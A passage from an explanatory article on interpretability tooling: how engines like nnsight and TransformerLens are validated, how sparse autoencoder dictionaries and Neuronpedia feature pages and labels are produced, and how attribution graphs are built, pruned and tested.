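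Lin reports that interp-engine has over 40 times the throughput of Hugging Face's library on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In a demonstration of one analysis on the same model, it finished about seven times faster, with identical outputs. The throughput gain matters for a busy website, but a single researcher may notice a speedup closer to sevenfold.

In tests on one GPU, *vLLM-Lens*, a plugin for vLLM, ran 8 to 44 times as fast as existing alternatives, but it is less flexible than nnsight or TransformerLens. nnsight can also run on vLLM, and the plugin's developers note that a planned version of nnsight closes the speed gap.

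### Checking that the code reads the model correctly

Running the original model code avoids the mistakes that come from rewriting it, but the original code can also change. *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) describes an update to Hugging Face's library that changed what the layers of Llama and Qwen models return. They had returned a list whose first item was a block of numbers, and after the update they returned the block itself. Existing experiments used `output[0]` to get the block, but the same code now selected the first prompt in the batch. Code that then selected the last token with `[:, -1]` would instead get the last number of every token's activation. It could still run without an error and produce a plausible graph.

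nnterp, a layer on top of nnsight, tests each model as it loads. It checks that activations have the expected shape, that attention weights sum to 1 and that interventions affect the output. These tests caught the Hugging Face change on its first day. Dumas nevertheless describes them as sanity checks, because subtler bugs can get past them.

TransformerLens tests more directly. Its documentation describes a four-phase suite, *verify_models*, that compares a wrapped model with the Hugging Face original, then with the old `HookedTransformer`, then with `HookedTransformer` again after weight processing, and finally uses GPT-2 to score the text the model writes. Contributors go through this suite when they submit a new adapter, so TransformerLens has something like mathlib's entry test, though for code.

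The suite covers far fewer models than the library can load. By default, each pass takes the ten most downloaded unverified models for each of 48 architectures, or at most 480 models. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Models*, a public table, lists each model's status and verification date, so users can look up a particular model. The suite doesn't cover Mamba models, which work differently from transformers and have separate tests.

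Lin and his collaborators validated interp-engine on more than 50 models by comparing its outputs with those of Hugging Face's library and other interpretability engines. They found and helped fix several wrong outputs from the other engines that users hadn't noticed. The announcement doesn't name the engines or describe the errors, so it's hard to say whether any published result depended on them. Anyone can rerun the comparison, because the scripts are in the project's public repository.

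When TransformerLens compares a wrapped model with the code inside the wrapper, it can't detect a bug in the Hugging Face code, because the bug affects both sides. Comparing engines that different people wrote gives stronger evidence that the code is correct, for the same reason that a second kernel is useful in Lean. But two engines can still contain the same error, especially if both borrow from Hugging Face.

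All these tests check the software. Passing them means that the researcher sees the numbers the model computed, but it doesn't establish what those numbers mean. For example, *J-Lens* describes a replication on GPT-2 that failed even though the code seems to have been correct. The method multiplies an activation by a matrix $J$ before converting it into scores for words. If $J$ is the identity matrix, which changes nothing, the method should give the same result as the logit lens, and in the replicator's code the two matched exactly. A separate check on the derivatives found a relative error below one in a million.

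Likewise, patching layer 6 could close 75% of the gap between the Louvre and the Colosseum in every engine. That measurement would be correct, but it wouldn't establish whether layer 6 is where the model works out which city a landmark is in.

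## What do the feature databases contain, and how does an entry get in?

Interpretability software reads long lists of numbers out of a model. In Google's Gemma 2 2B, each token has 2,304 of these numbers at every layer. Researchers train sparse autoencoders to rewrite such lists as a few features, and Neuronpedia publishes a page about each feature. The pages contain both measurements and guesses, and the easiest way to tell them apart is to follow how a page is made.

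### Training a dictionary

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, describe the dictionaries that Google DeepMind released for its Gemma 3 models. For an activation $x$, each SAE computes

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder, on the left, gives every feature in the dictionary a score, and the function $\sigma$ sets most of the scores to zero. The nonzero scores are the strengths of the active features. The decoder, on the right, multiplies each strength by that feature's direction, which is one column of $W_{\text{dec}}$. It then adds the results and a constant to get $\hat{x}$, an approximation of the original activation.

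Dictionaries use different functions for $\sigma$. A TopK SAE keeps the $K$ highest scores. Google DeepMind prefers JumpReLU, which gives each feature its own threshold and sets any score below it to zero.

Training adjusts the weights and thresholds to make a loss as small as possible:

$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|f(x)\|_0$$

The reconstruction error $\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2$ measures how far the approximation is from the original. The sparsity penalty is the number of active features, $\|f(x)\|_0$, multiplied by a constant $\lambda$ that the researcher chooses.

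Suppose an activation has only three numbers, $x = (3.1, 3.9, 2.0)$, and the dictionary has four directions: $d_1 = (1, 0, 0)$, $d_2 = (0, 1, 0)$, $d_3 = (0, 0, 1)$ and $d_4 = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$. With the constants set to zero, here are two ways to rewrite $x$:

| Rewriting | Result | Error | Loss if $\lambda = 0.1$ | Loss if $\lambda = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3.1d_1 + 3.9d_2 + 2.0d_3$ | (3.1, 3.9, 2.0) | 0 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
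| $2.0d_3 + 4.98d_4$ | (2.988, 3.984, 2.0) | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.04 |

Training favours the slightly wrong version with two features when $\lambda$ is larger, and the exact version with three when it is smaller. The activation is the same in both cases, so whether feature 4 is active depends partly on somebody's choice of $\lambda$. In practice, McDougall and colleagues penalise departures from a target number of active features, such as 10, 50 or 150.

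Training relies on the slope of the loss, but the count of active features has no usable slope because a small change to a threshold usually leaves the count unchanged. McDougall and colleagues therefore use an approximate slope. They train on batches of 4,096 activations, recorded while the model processes text similar to its own training data. The concepts aren't specified in advance, so the features an SAE learns depend heavily on this text. Google's PAIR research group mapped 16,384 Gemma Scope features and found that many concern programming, which probably reflects the training data.

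A transcoder has an encoder and decoder of the same form as an SAE's, but it is trained to reproduce an MLP's output instead of its own input. Some of the transcoders in Gemma Scope 2 also have a direct linear path from input to output, $W_{\text{skip}}\,x$. This path handles the linear part of the MLP's computation, so the features only have to account for the rest.

The finished dictionary is a file of numbers, about 75 million of them for 16,384 features on Gemma 2 2B. To use it properly, a newcomer has to prepare activations the way its makers did. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which measures the reconstruction error of 44 released dictionaries, shows how much this preparation varies. The makers of Gemma Scope and Llama Scope left out special tokens, such as the one that marks the start of a text. Users of OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries have to centre and normalise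 each activation first. For Qwen-Scope, Alibaba filters out unusually large activations but doesn't specify the exact threshold, so outsiders can't tell exactly which activations the dictionary is meant to cover.

### From weights to a public page

Neuronpedia's README explains how to submit a dictionary, using one that David Chanin trained on Gemma 2 2B as the example.

1. The researcher uploads the weights to Hugging Face, the site where most open models are stored.
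2. She adds an entry to the registry of SAELens, the library that most people use to train and load SAEs. The registry is a text file. Chanin's entry has a unique name for the set, `gemma-2-2b-res-matryoshka-dc`, followed by the model and the Hugging Face location. Each dictionary in the set then has its own line for the hook point, the average number of active features (40) and the address it will have on Neuronpedia.
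3. She runs a program that feeds the model 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens each, or about 3.1 million tokens. For every feature it stores how often the feature is active, the passages that activate it most strongly, and the output tokens that it promotes or suppresses. This takes between half an hour and a few hours.
4. She converts the files to Neuronpedia's format and contacts the team, who have to upload them to the public store.
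5. A language model writes a label from the stored material, and the feature's page shows the result.

After step 2, anyone can load the dictionary by giving SAELens two names, `release` for the set and `sae_id` for the dictionary. The library also loads dictionaries that aren't in the registry if someone trained them with SAELens and put them on Hugging Face. SAELens works with activations of the right size from TransformerLens, nnsight or any other source.

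SAEDashboard, the program in step 3, is based on a tool by Callum McDougall that reproduced Anthropic's feature displays. Neuronpedia's layout therefore comes from a design Anthropic made for its own research.

Every page has an address with three parts: model, dictionary and index. Neuronpedia's *Sparse Autoencoder* explains that in `GPT2-SMALL@9-RES-JB`, for example, 9 is the layer, RES stands for the residual stream, and JB for Joseph Bloom. His 12 dictionaries, one for each layer, form a set. One or more sets make up a release, which usually accompanies a research paper.

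### What a feature page contains

Neuronpedia's page for feature 76 in a Gemma Scope transcoder for layer 24 of Gemma 2 2B is typical. The table also includes the passage, score and vote fields that Neuronpedia's *SAE Features* describes for feature pages in general.

| Field | Feature 76 | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Address | `gemma-2-2b`, `24-gemmascope-transcoder-16k`, 76 | Naming scheme and position in the dictionary |
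| Hook name | `blocks.24.ln2.hook_normalized` | Settings somebody entered |
| Architecture and size | JumpReLU transcoder, 16,384 features | Settings somebody entered |
| Sample | 24,576 prompts from a public text collection, the Pile | Settings of the run |
| Activation density | 6.628% | Measured on the sample |
| Top activations | Passages, with the feature's strength at each token | Measured on the sample |
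| Positive and negative logits | "release" 2.67, "Release" 2.53; "Hentet" −0.90 | Calculated from the weights |
| Similar features | Features with nearly the same direction | Calculated from the weights |
| Labels | "related to release"; "articles that cite reports and authorities to make claims about a topic" | Interpretation by a language model |
| Scores, votes, comments | Vary from page to page | Judgements by language models and users |

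The logits come from applying the logit lens to a feature's direction. The calculation is exact but ignores the later layers. Only one layer follows layer 24 in this model, so the tokens are probably a good guide here, and the ten most promoted are all forms of "release". They can be much less informative elsewhere. For a feature from layer 17 of Llama 3.1 8B, Neuronpedia lists fragments such as "ENCH" and ".fil", with values of 0.10 or less.

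A feature's measurements depend on the text sampled. Neuronpedia's page for a feature in a dictionary from the company Goodfire uses 10,000 prompts from chatbot conversations, so its density of 0.598% isn't directly comparable with the 6.628% for feature 76. Another feature has a density of 0.000%, no known activations and no label, but it still has a Neuronpedia page because its dictionary contains that index. The feature might respond to text that the sample lacked, or to nothing.

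The top passages are also unrepresentative, since they show only where a feature responds most strongly. To compensate, Neuronpedia lets visitors type in their own text and see how strongly the feature responds to it.

Even the settings can be wrong. The page for feature 76 lists the Pile as the dataset behind both the sample and the dictionary, whereas *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) lists Gemma Scope's training data as proprietary. Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it* download page offers dictionaries trained on a chat model with 4 billion parameters, but one sentence names the base model with 270 million parameters instead. Both look like copying errors. A reader would have no reason to suspect them, and no check like mathlib's compiler rejects a setting that doesn't match the data.

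### How a label is written

Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote both labels for feature 76, using different methods. The label about articles and authorities came from a method that OpenAI developed, which shows the model a list of tokens and how strongly the feature activates on each. The label about "release" came from Neuronpedia's own method, modelled on Anthropic's. According to Neuronpedia's *np_max-act-logits*, this method gives the model the token with the highest activation, 24 tokens of text around it, and the ten output tokens that the feature promotes most.

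At best, each label describes part of the feature's behaviour, because the feature is active on about one token in 15 and ordinary text mentions releases or cites authorities far less often. Both labels may be right about the part they describe, since one concerns the text that activates the feature and the other seems to concern the feature's effect on the output.

Labels can also differ when the method stays the same. Given the passage "study population was non-consecutively included", Gemini 2.0 Flash labelled a feature "con", which is a piece of a word, and GPT-4.1 nano labelled it "science/tech", which is the passage's topic. But Gemini and Claude 3.5 Haiku both labelled a feature in Llama 3.1 8B "consciousness". Testing which labels are accurate takes separate experiments, and many labels have no score.

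Neuronpedia has so many labels because they are cheap to produce. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimated that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 with earlier methods. At those rates, 50 million labels would cost about $43,000 with Llama, $280,000 with Claude or $6.7 million with earlier methods.

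Labels are also easy to replace. In November 2025 the team regenerated many of the Gemma Scope labels with a method it had designed for newer reasoning models (Neuronpedia, *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b*). Replacing a label doesn't change the feature's direction, but someone who searches for the old wording may no longer find the feature.

Lin and Chanin have tried a more unusual method, labelling features with a natural language autoencoder. This is a pair of models, one that turns an activation into text and one that turns the text back into an activation. They gave the first model a feature's direction in place of an activation, and it sometimes produced a label that fitted the feature's top passages. One advantage is that nobody has to decide how to word a prompt or which passages to include. They call the experiment very unscientific and say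 they have no idea why it sometimes works.

### What is in the database

Neuronpedia's home page advertises a search over 50 million features and vectors, more than five terabytes of data, and 40 models (up from 11 in March 2025). The 50 million figure is probably an outdated minimum, because *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026) puts the count for Gemma Scope 2 alone at over 64 million.

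Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) reports that making the release required storing about 110 petabytes of data and training over a trillion parameters. The other large releases are Llama Scope, from the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University, and *Qwen-Scope* (2026), from Alibaba. Goodfire released two dictionaries in January 2025 and described them in *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*.

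| Release | Models | Places covered | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 in five sizes, base and chat versions | Residual stream, attention and MLP outputs, and transcoders, at every layer | Proprietary, plus public chat prompts for the chat versions |
| Qwen-Scope | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | Residual stream at every layer | Proprietary |
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | Residual stream, attention and MLP outputs, and transcoders, at every layer | SlimPajama, which is public |
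| Goodfire | Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B | Layer 19 and layer 50 respectively | A public set of chatbot conversations |

Individuals have contributed many of the rest. Joseph Bloom trained the early GPT-2 dictionaries, Andy Arditi contributed dictionaries for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, and Chanin contributed dictionaries for Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 and Olmo 3, among other models.

The total number of features is a poor measure of how much researchers have discovered. For the residual stream after layer 17 of the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, McDougall and colleagues list four dictionary sizes, from about 16,000 to a million features, and three sparsity targets. That makes 12 dictionaries and about 4.2 million numbered features for one place in one model. Many of these features must represent the same things at different levels of detail. The overlap is deliberate, because researchers want to choose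 a dictionary that suits their purpose.

Many public dictionaries have no feature pages. For Qwen3.5-27B, for example, Alibaba trained two dictionaries at each of 64 layers. In May 2026, Lin and Chanin announced Neuronpedia support for layer 31. Researchers can download the dictionaries for the other layers, but they have to generate their own passages and labels.

### Who decides, and who pays

Neuronpedia's developers decide what goes on the site. The site's *Upload Your SAEs* asks researchers to fill in a short form, promises a reply within 72 hours and describes the process as "somewhat manual". Engineering time seems to be the main limit. Lin said in 2025 that collaborations didn't scale well because his team had to build and check so much for each one. He hoped that making the code open source would let researchers do more of this work themselves.

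No step in the README tests whether a dictionary's features mean anything or whether the labels are right. Like mathlib, Neuronpedia has people who decide what belongs, but it has no equivalent of the kernel. Neuronpedia's *Privacy Policy & Terms of Use* (2025) disclaims any guarantee that the site's content is correct. Once a page exists, any registered user can vote on its labels or add a new one.

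Researchers who don't want to wait can run their own copy of Neuronpedia. The software has the MIT licence, which allows reuse for almost any purpose, and Decode applies the same licence to Neuronpedia's data. Dictionary makers choose their own licence terms. Gemma Scope 2, for instance, has a Creative Commons licence that requires only attribution.

Neuronpedia carries no advertising, and there are no plans to make money from it. Johnny Lin requested funding for the site in early 2024 in Neuronpedia's *Platform for interpretability researchers, especially those creating/using Sparse Autoencoders*. He wrote that earlier grants had run out and he was paying for the site himself. He did all the programming and worked more than 70 hours a week. He asked for $250,000 to cover a year, including $3,000 to $5,000 a month for servers and databases. The Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund, then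 supported the project. Its backers now include Open Philanthropy, Manifund and Anthropic, which also supplies several of the site's main tools.

The largest public collection of model features depends on donations and a small team. The exports somewhat reduce the risk of losing the data, since anyone can download the passages, labels and settings and keep them if the site closes.

### The unit keeps changing

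Lin's funding request was inspired by the databases of genes, proteins and diseases that biomedical researchers share. Lin admitted in the request that nobody yet knew which kinds of data about neural networks would be most useful to share. Neuronpedia has since changed what it catalogues several times.

Neuronpedia began with neurons and turned to SAE features in 2024. In 2025 it added transcoder features and "concepts" from a Stanford project that offered an alternative to SAEs. In January 2026 it added the Assistant Axis, a single vector in Llama 3.3 70B that indicates how close the model is to its usual character as an assistant. Visitors can watch a conversation drift along this direction and compare the ordinary model with one whose activations are kept within a limit along it. The direction isn't part of a dictionary of thousands of features, and it is interesting because of what it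 is claimed to show about the model's character.

Natural language autoencoders followed in May. A visitor picks a token in a conversation and gets a paragraph of text about the activation at that point. There is no list of possible entries to browse, unlike with feature pages, which each describe a feature with a fixed number.

Neuronpedia has since added HeadVis, a viewer for attention heads, in June, the Jacobian Lens in July, and an improved version of the lens in October, according to its blog, *The Residual Stream*. For the Jacobian Lens, the method involved in the failed GPT-2 replication, Neuronpedia has to store a matrix, and the words the lens outputs depend on the prompt.

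Neuronpedia also includes neurons again. Its *Introduction* lists 8.6 million neurons in 10 models and more than 36,000 attention heads in 37 models. Neither needs a dictionary. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already made basic research on SAEs a lower priority when it released Gemma Scope 2.

Neuronpedia is more useful because it expanded beyond the neurons of GPT-2 small, but each time it adopts a new unit, earlier findings are still described in terms of the old ones. If somebody establishes what feature 76 does, a researcher who works with attention heads or the Jacobian Lens needs new experiments to find out what that implies for their own work. Mathlib has always used the declaration as its unit, so a new theorem can cite an old definition directly.

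## What does a published attribution graph record?

An attribution graph shows how the many features behind a model's answer to a single prompt affect one another, whereas a feature page describes one feature on its own. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method for making attribution graphs, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model.

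### From a model to a graph

The first step is to replace the model's MLPs with transcoders, whose sparse features are easier to read. An ordinary (per-layer) transcoder imitates one layer. Ameisen and colleagues prefer a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read from one layer but can contribute to the output of that layer's MLP and every later one. Its approximation of the MLP output $y^\ell$ at layer $\ell$ is

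$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

where $a^{\ell'}$ contains the strengths of the features in layer $\ell'$, and the decoder $W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}$ turns them into a contribution to layer $\ell$. The one for Haiku has 30 million features.

The approximation is imperfect, and its errors build up across layers. The second step therefore records the error $y^\ell - \hat{y}^\ell$ at every layer and token of the prompt and adds it back as a constant. The replacement then produces exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt. This match is not evidence that the transcoder is good, because even a useless transcoder would match once its larger errors were added back.

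The third step freezes the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier tokens, and the numbers that normalisation divides by. Both keep their values from the original run. Otherwise, doubling a feature's strength could also change where the model attends, and its effects wouldn't simply double. With both frozen, the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier in the model.

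The fourth step computes those contributions, which become the edges of the graph. The edge from a feature $s$ to a later feature $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t}, \qquad w_{s\to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s\to\ell}\right)^{\top} J_{\ell\to\ell_t}\, W_{\text{enc},t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the strength of $s$ on this prompt. The decoder vector is what $s$ writes at layer $\ell$, the matrix $J$ describes how the frozen model carries it to where $t$ reads, and the encoder vector is the direction $t$ responds to. Edges also start from the prompt's tokens and error nodes, and some end at candidate output words. No edges lead into an error node, so a path traced backwards stops there.

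Even a short prompt can give millions of edges, so the last step prunes the graph. The software takes the absolute size of each edge and rescales the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. If $N$ is the resulting matrix, then

$$B = N + N^2 + N^3 + \cdots = (I - N)^{-1} - I$$

adds up the direct and indirect paths between every pair of nodes. By default, the software keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. This typically removes nine nodes in ten and leaves about one edge in 500. Ameisen and colleagues call these thresholds arbitrary. For one prompt about an acronym, the default left 55 nodes and a threshold of 95% left 236, so two people can publish quite different graphs of the same run.

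### A graph with three nodes

Suppose a graph has only a "Dallas" feature, a "Texas" feature and the output word *Austin*. All the numbers here are invented.

| Edge | Strength of source, $a_s$ | $w_{s\to t}$ | Edge weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas → Texas | 4 | 0.75 | 3 |
| Dallas → *Austin* | 4 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Texas → *Austin* | 3 | 2 | 6 |

The Texas feature receives 3. If its threshold is 1, it becomes active with strength 3. *Austin* receives 8: 2 directly from Dallas and 6 through Texas. After rescaling, the edges into *Austin* are 0.25 from Dallas and 0.75 from Texas. The influence of Texas is 0.75, and the influence of Dallas is 0.25 + 0.75 × 1 = 1, since everything in this small graph starts with Dallas.

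Suppose somebody turns Dallas down from 4 to 1. Texas would receive only 0.75, which is below its threshold, so it would switch off and *Austin* would get 0.5. Simple proportion would give *Austin* 2, a quarter of 8. The edge weights describe the computation at the feature strengths on this prompt, and a large enough change can make them wrong.

### The state containing Dallas

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered *Austin*. The model might have found the state first and then the capital, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

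The researchers looked at the passages that activate each feature in the graph, labelled the features by hand and merged similar ones into groups they call supernodes. One path runs from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "say Austin". Another runs from "capital" to "say a capital" to "say Austin". A "say" feature promotes a particular output. The graph also contains a shortcut that doesn't depend on the intermediate step, so Haiku seems to use both the intermediate step and the shortcut.

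So far the finding describes the replacement model, and Haiku itself may work differently. To test whether it holds in Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues changed the strengths of whole groups of features in that model. They had already fixed the labels and groups.

- Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and left "say a capital" largely unaffected. Haiku then named other state capitals.
- Suppressing "say a capital" made Haiku continue with something other than a capital.
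- On a matching prompt about Oakland, they found a "California" group. Back on the Dallas prompt, they suppressed "Texas" and activated "California", and Haiku answered *Sacramento*.

These tests aren't equally informative. Ameisen and colleagues point out that, with attention frozen, intervening on one feature is almost certain to show its direct effect on another, because the same weights produce both the edge and the effect. So finding that suppressing "Dallas" weakens "Texas" is weak evidence. It is stronger evidence when the change carries through later steps to the answer, as it did in the *Sacramento* case.

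Hanna and colleagues repeated the swap on Gemma 2 2B, a much smaller model whose weights are public. Initially, *Austin* was the top answer with a probability of 44%. After they multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to 10 times their original strength, *Sacramento* became the top answer with 30% and *Austin* fell to 9%. These changes are much larger than switching a feature off. Ameisen and colleagues also needed negative multiples in many of their tests, and suspect this is because the features capture only part of each mechanism.

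Visitors to Neuronpedia can run tests like this in a browser. In *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, Lin (2025) suppressed the Texas step in the hosted graph, and the output was *Albany*, the capital of New York. Lin calls the result pretty strong evidence but not proof.

### circuit-tracer

Hanna and colleagues' library, circuit-tracer, automates the whole procedure except the interpretation. A user loads a model and its transcoders, then calls one function, `attribute`, with a prompt. The function traces back from the ten most likely next tokens, or from fewer if fewer account for 95% of the probability. The user then prunes the graph, labels and groups its nodes in a browser, and runs interventions.

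The first release worked with per-layer transcoders, and version 0.2.0 added cross-layer ones in August 2025. Version 0.3.1, which Chanin and colleagues announced in January 2026, can use nnsight to run any model from Hugging Face's Transformers library if someone writes a short mapping of the model's parts. According to the documentation for version 0.5.0, which was released from a copy of Hanna and colleagues' code, the nnsight option is still experimental, and it is slower and uses more memory than the default, TransformerLens.

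The method works on "any model" only if there is a transcoder for every MLP in it. Public sets of transcoders exist for several model families, including Gemma 3 up to 27 billion parameters. Other models need a set to be trained. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on one H100, a high-end GPU, and that training one with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter version would take about 3,800 hours.

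### The graph file and its validator

Neuronpedia stores a graph as JSON, a structured text format that most programming languages can read. Its *Upload Graph & Feature Details Instructions and Validators* gives the schema, which lists the fields a file must or may have.

| Part of the file | Required | Optional |
|---|---|---|
| `metadata` | Short name, model, prompt, tokens | Addresses of the transcoders, name and version of the software, settings, pruning thresholds, creator, date |
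| `nodes` | Two identifiers, feature number, layer, token position, type, label | Influence, activation |
| `links` | Source, target, weight | |
| `qParams` | The part itself, which may be empty | Pinned nodes and supernodes |

A node in Hanna and colleagues' hosted Dallas graph, for example, has the identifier `20_15589_9`, which means feature 15589 in layer 20 at token position 9. It is one of six features in the group "Texas", all at the token *Dallas*.

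Storing the exact prompt helps readers repeat an experiment. Hanna and colleagues give the prompt as "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is" in their text, but as "Fact: The state containing Dallas has its capital in" in their chart of probabilities. The token positions in the hosted graph fit the first wording. Without the graph, a reader would have to guess which wording was used.

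Researchers can paste a file into Neuronpedia's validator before uploading it. The validator reports missing fields and values of the wrong type, such as text where a weight should be a number. This ensures that the website can display the graph, which is the purpose stated in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025).

The schema doesn't check whether a file's contents are true. A file with invented weights or an empty label on every node would pass. The ends of a link don't have to be nodes in the file, and the file doesn't have to contain any nodes. The schema doesn't require interventions and has no field for their results. The `scan` field was meant to identify both the model and its transcoders, but Neuronpedia uses it only for the model's name, and the fields that do identify the transcoders are optional. A comparable check in Lean would confirm that a theorem had a name,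 a statement and some text where the proof should be, without running the kernel.

Neuronpedia's users had generated almost 5,000 graphs by June 2025 and over 7,000 by August. Most of these are probably people trying things out, and the count doesn't show how many graphs anyone has interpreted or tested. Anthropic's release included extra graphs that its researchers hadn't analysed, as an invitation to others. Neuronpedia also displays Anthropic's graphs of Haiku, which outsiders can explore but can't recompute because Haiku's weights aren't public.

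### How much a graph captures

One way to evaluate a transcoder is to test how well the replacement model matches the original without its errors added back. With Ameisen and colleagues' largest cross-layer transcoder for an 18-layer research model, which had 10 million features, the replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of a varied set of prompts. They excluded prompts on which the original model was wrong or more than 80% confident, which removed the easiest cases. Even so, the replacement's explanations need checking if its predictions differ from the model's half the time.

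A second measure, the replacement score, is the share of influence on a single graph's output that traces back to the prompt's tokens rather than to error nodes. If an error node added 1 to the Texas feature in the three-node example, the feature would have a strength of 4 and contribute 8 of the 10 units reaching *Austin*. A quarter of those 8 units, or a fifth of the total, would come from the error, so the score would be 0.8 if the prompt fully accounted for the Dallas feature. For one real prompt, about how to contact a patent office, the graph scored 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with per-layer ones.

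Sometimes error nodes hide the computation a graph is meant to explain. Ameisen and colleagues graphed Haiku's refusal of a malware request written with scrambled spelling and capitals. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled tokens were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show where the refusal came from.

Freezing attention causes a different gap. When Haiku is asked what year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, it answers "B". The graph traces this answer to a feature that marks option B as correct, but it doesn't show how the model identified that option as correct, because that step runs through attention. Lin and colleagues describe an extension from OpenMOSS that adds attention features and shows why they connect one token to another. Neuronpedia can produce these graphs for the small model Qwen3-1.7B, including a new version of the Dallas graph.

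Cross-layer transcoders can also leave out steps that the model takes. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph made with per-layer transcoders has a chain of seven Copenhagen features in successive layers. The cross-layer version reduces them to features in layer 1, which makes the graph much easier to read. But the per-layer graph also shows Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, which the cross-layer graph can't show. If the model works this way, the simpler graph is wrong about the mechanism.

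In a more systematic test over 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues also switched off each feature in each graph and compared the effects on later features with the influence the graph assigned. The rank correlation was 0.72, so the graphs are a fairly good guide to which features affect which others. They then compared how the replacement model and the original model responded to the same disturbance. One layer later, the two responses pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

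Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They were judging their own method and had no fixed test. They add that their published examples are the successes, and that even these cover only a small fraction of what the model does.

### A mechanism that was already known

Researchers can judge the method by applying it to a behaviour that has already been explained by other means. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 small tends to continue with a number above 11. In 2023 Michael Hanna and two colleagues traced this to particular MLP neurons, which promote years after the first date and suppress earlier ones.

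Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* describes a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features for the same model. Its token accuracy was 59%, in line with Ameisen and colleagues' results. The researchers made a graph for the 1711 prompt, picked the features with the strongest effects on the answer, and measured what each one did for about 100 starting years.

They found features that promote larger numbers, without the original study's laborious experiments, but the details were different. The most influential feature for the answer 18 promotes years above 60 almost regardless of the starting year, so it would promote 62 even after 1790. Another has an effect only when the starting year is 11, which looks more like an entry in a lookup table than a comparison. A third promotes small numbers, the opposite of what the task needs, and a fourth promotes even numbers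 after odd ones.

Goodfire's researchers suggest that some features may have little to do with the task because they were chosen from a single prompt. The transcoder may also split one general mechanism into many narrow pieces. The replication therefore supports the claim that circuit tracing finds relevant features, but someone with only this graph would probably describe the mechanism differently than the 2023 study did.

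In August 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind pooled their experience in *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape*. Several teams had written their own versions of the method and reproduced many of the original findings on small open models. Gemma 2 2B, for instance, used both the Texas step and a shortcut. The paper also found that in many cases there were too many error nodes to trace the important circuits.

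Four of the teams compared transcoder designs. Cross-layer transcoders generally gave better replacement scores than per-layer ones with the same number of parameters, but the difference wasn't large. In another test, they trained GPT-2 transcoders further to bring the replacement model's predictions closer to the original model's. The predictions improved, but the replacement score fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705. A transcoder that better imitates the model's output may therefore give slightly worse graphs.

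### From one prompt to many

Lindsey and colleagues call their examples existence proofs. They show, for instance, that Haiku goes through Texas on at least one prompt. A graph for 57 + 39 covers only that sum, unlike a mathlib theorem about addition that holds for all $a$ and $b$. The August 2025 report by Lindsey and colleagues compares a graph to an execution trace, a log of what a program did on one input. Researchers would have to test other cities and wordings before claiming that Haiku generally finds the state before the capital.

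A search for features shared across many graphs may find none. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during", and no feature was active on all twelve. Each "say during" feature covered only some contexts, and larger dictionaries seemed to make the features narrower. Someone therefore has to decide, usually by hand, which features count as the same thing.

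Ameisen and colleagues also tried to avoid prompts altogether. Part of the connection between two features, the virtual weight $V_{st}$, depends only on the transcoder and is the same for every input. But with millions of features, many pairs have large virtual weights even though they are never active together. The researchers therefore multiplied each weight by a measure of how active $s$ is when $t$ is active:

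$$V_{st}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_t a_s]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\, V_{st}$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over a large body of text. Many more of the strongest connections then made sense. The correction fails for suppression, however: if $s$ always switches $t$ off, the two are never active together and the weight becomes zero.

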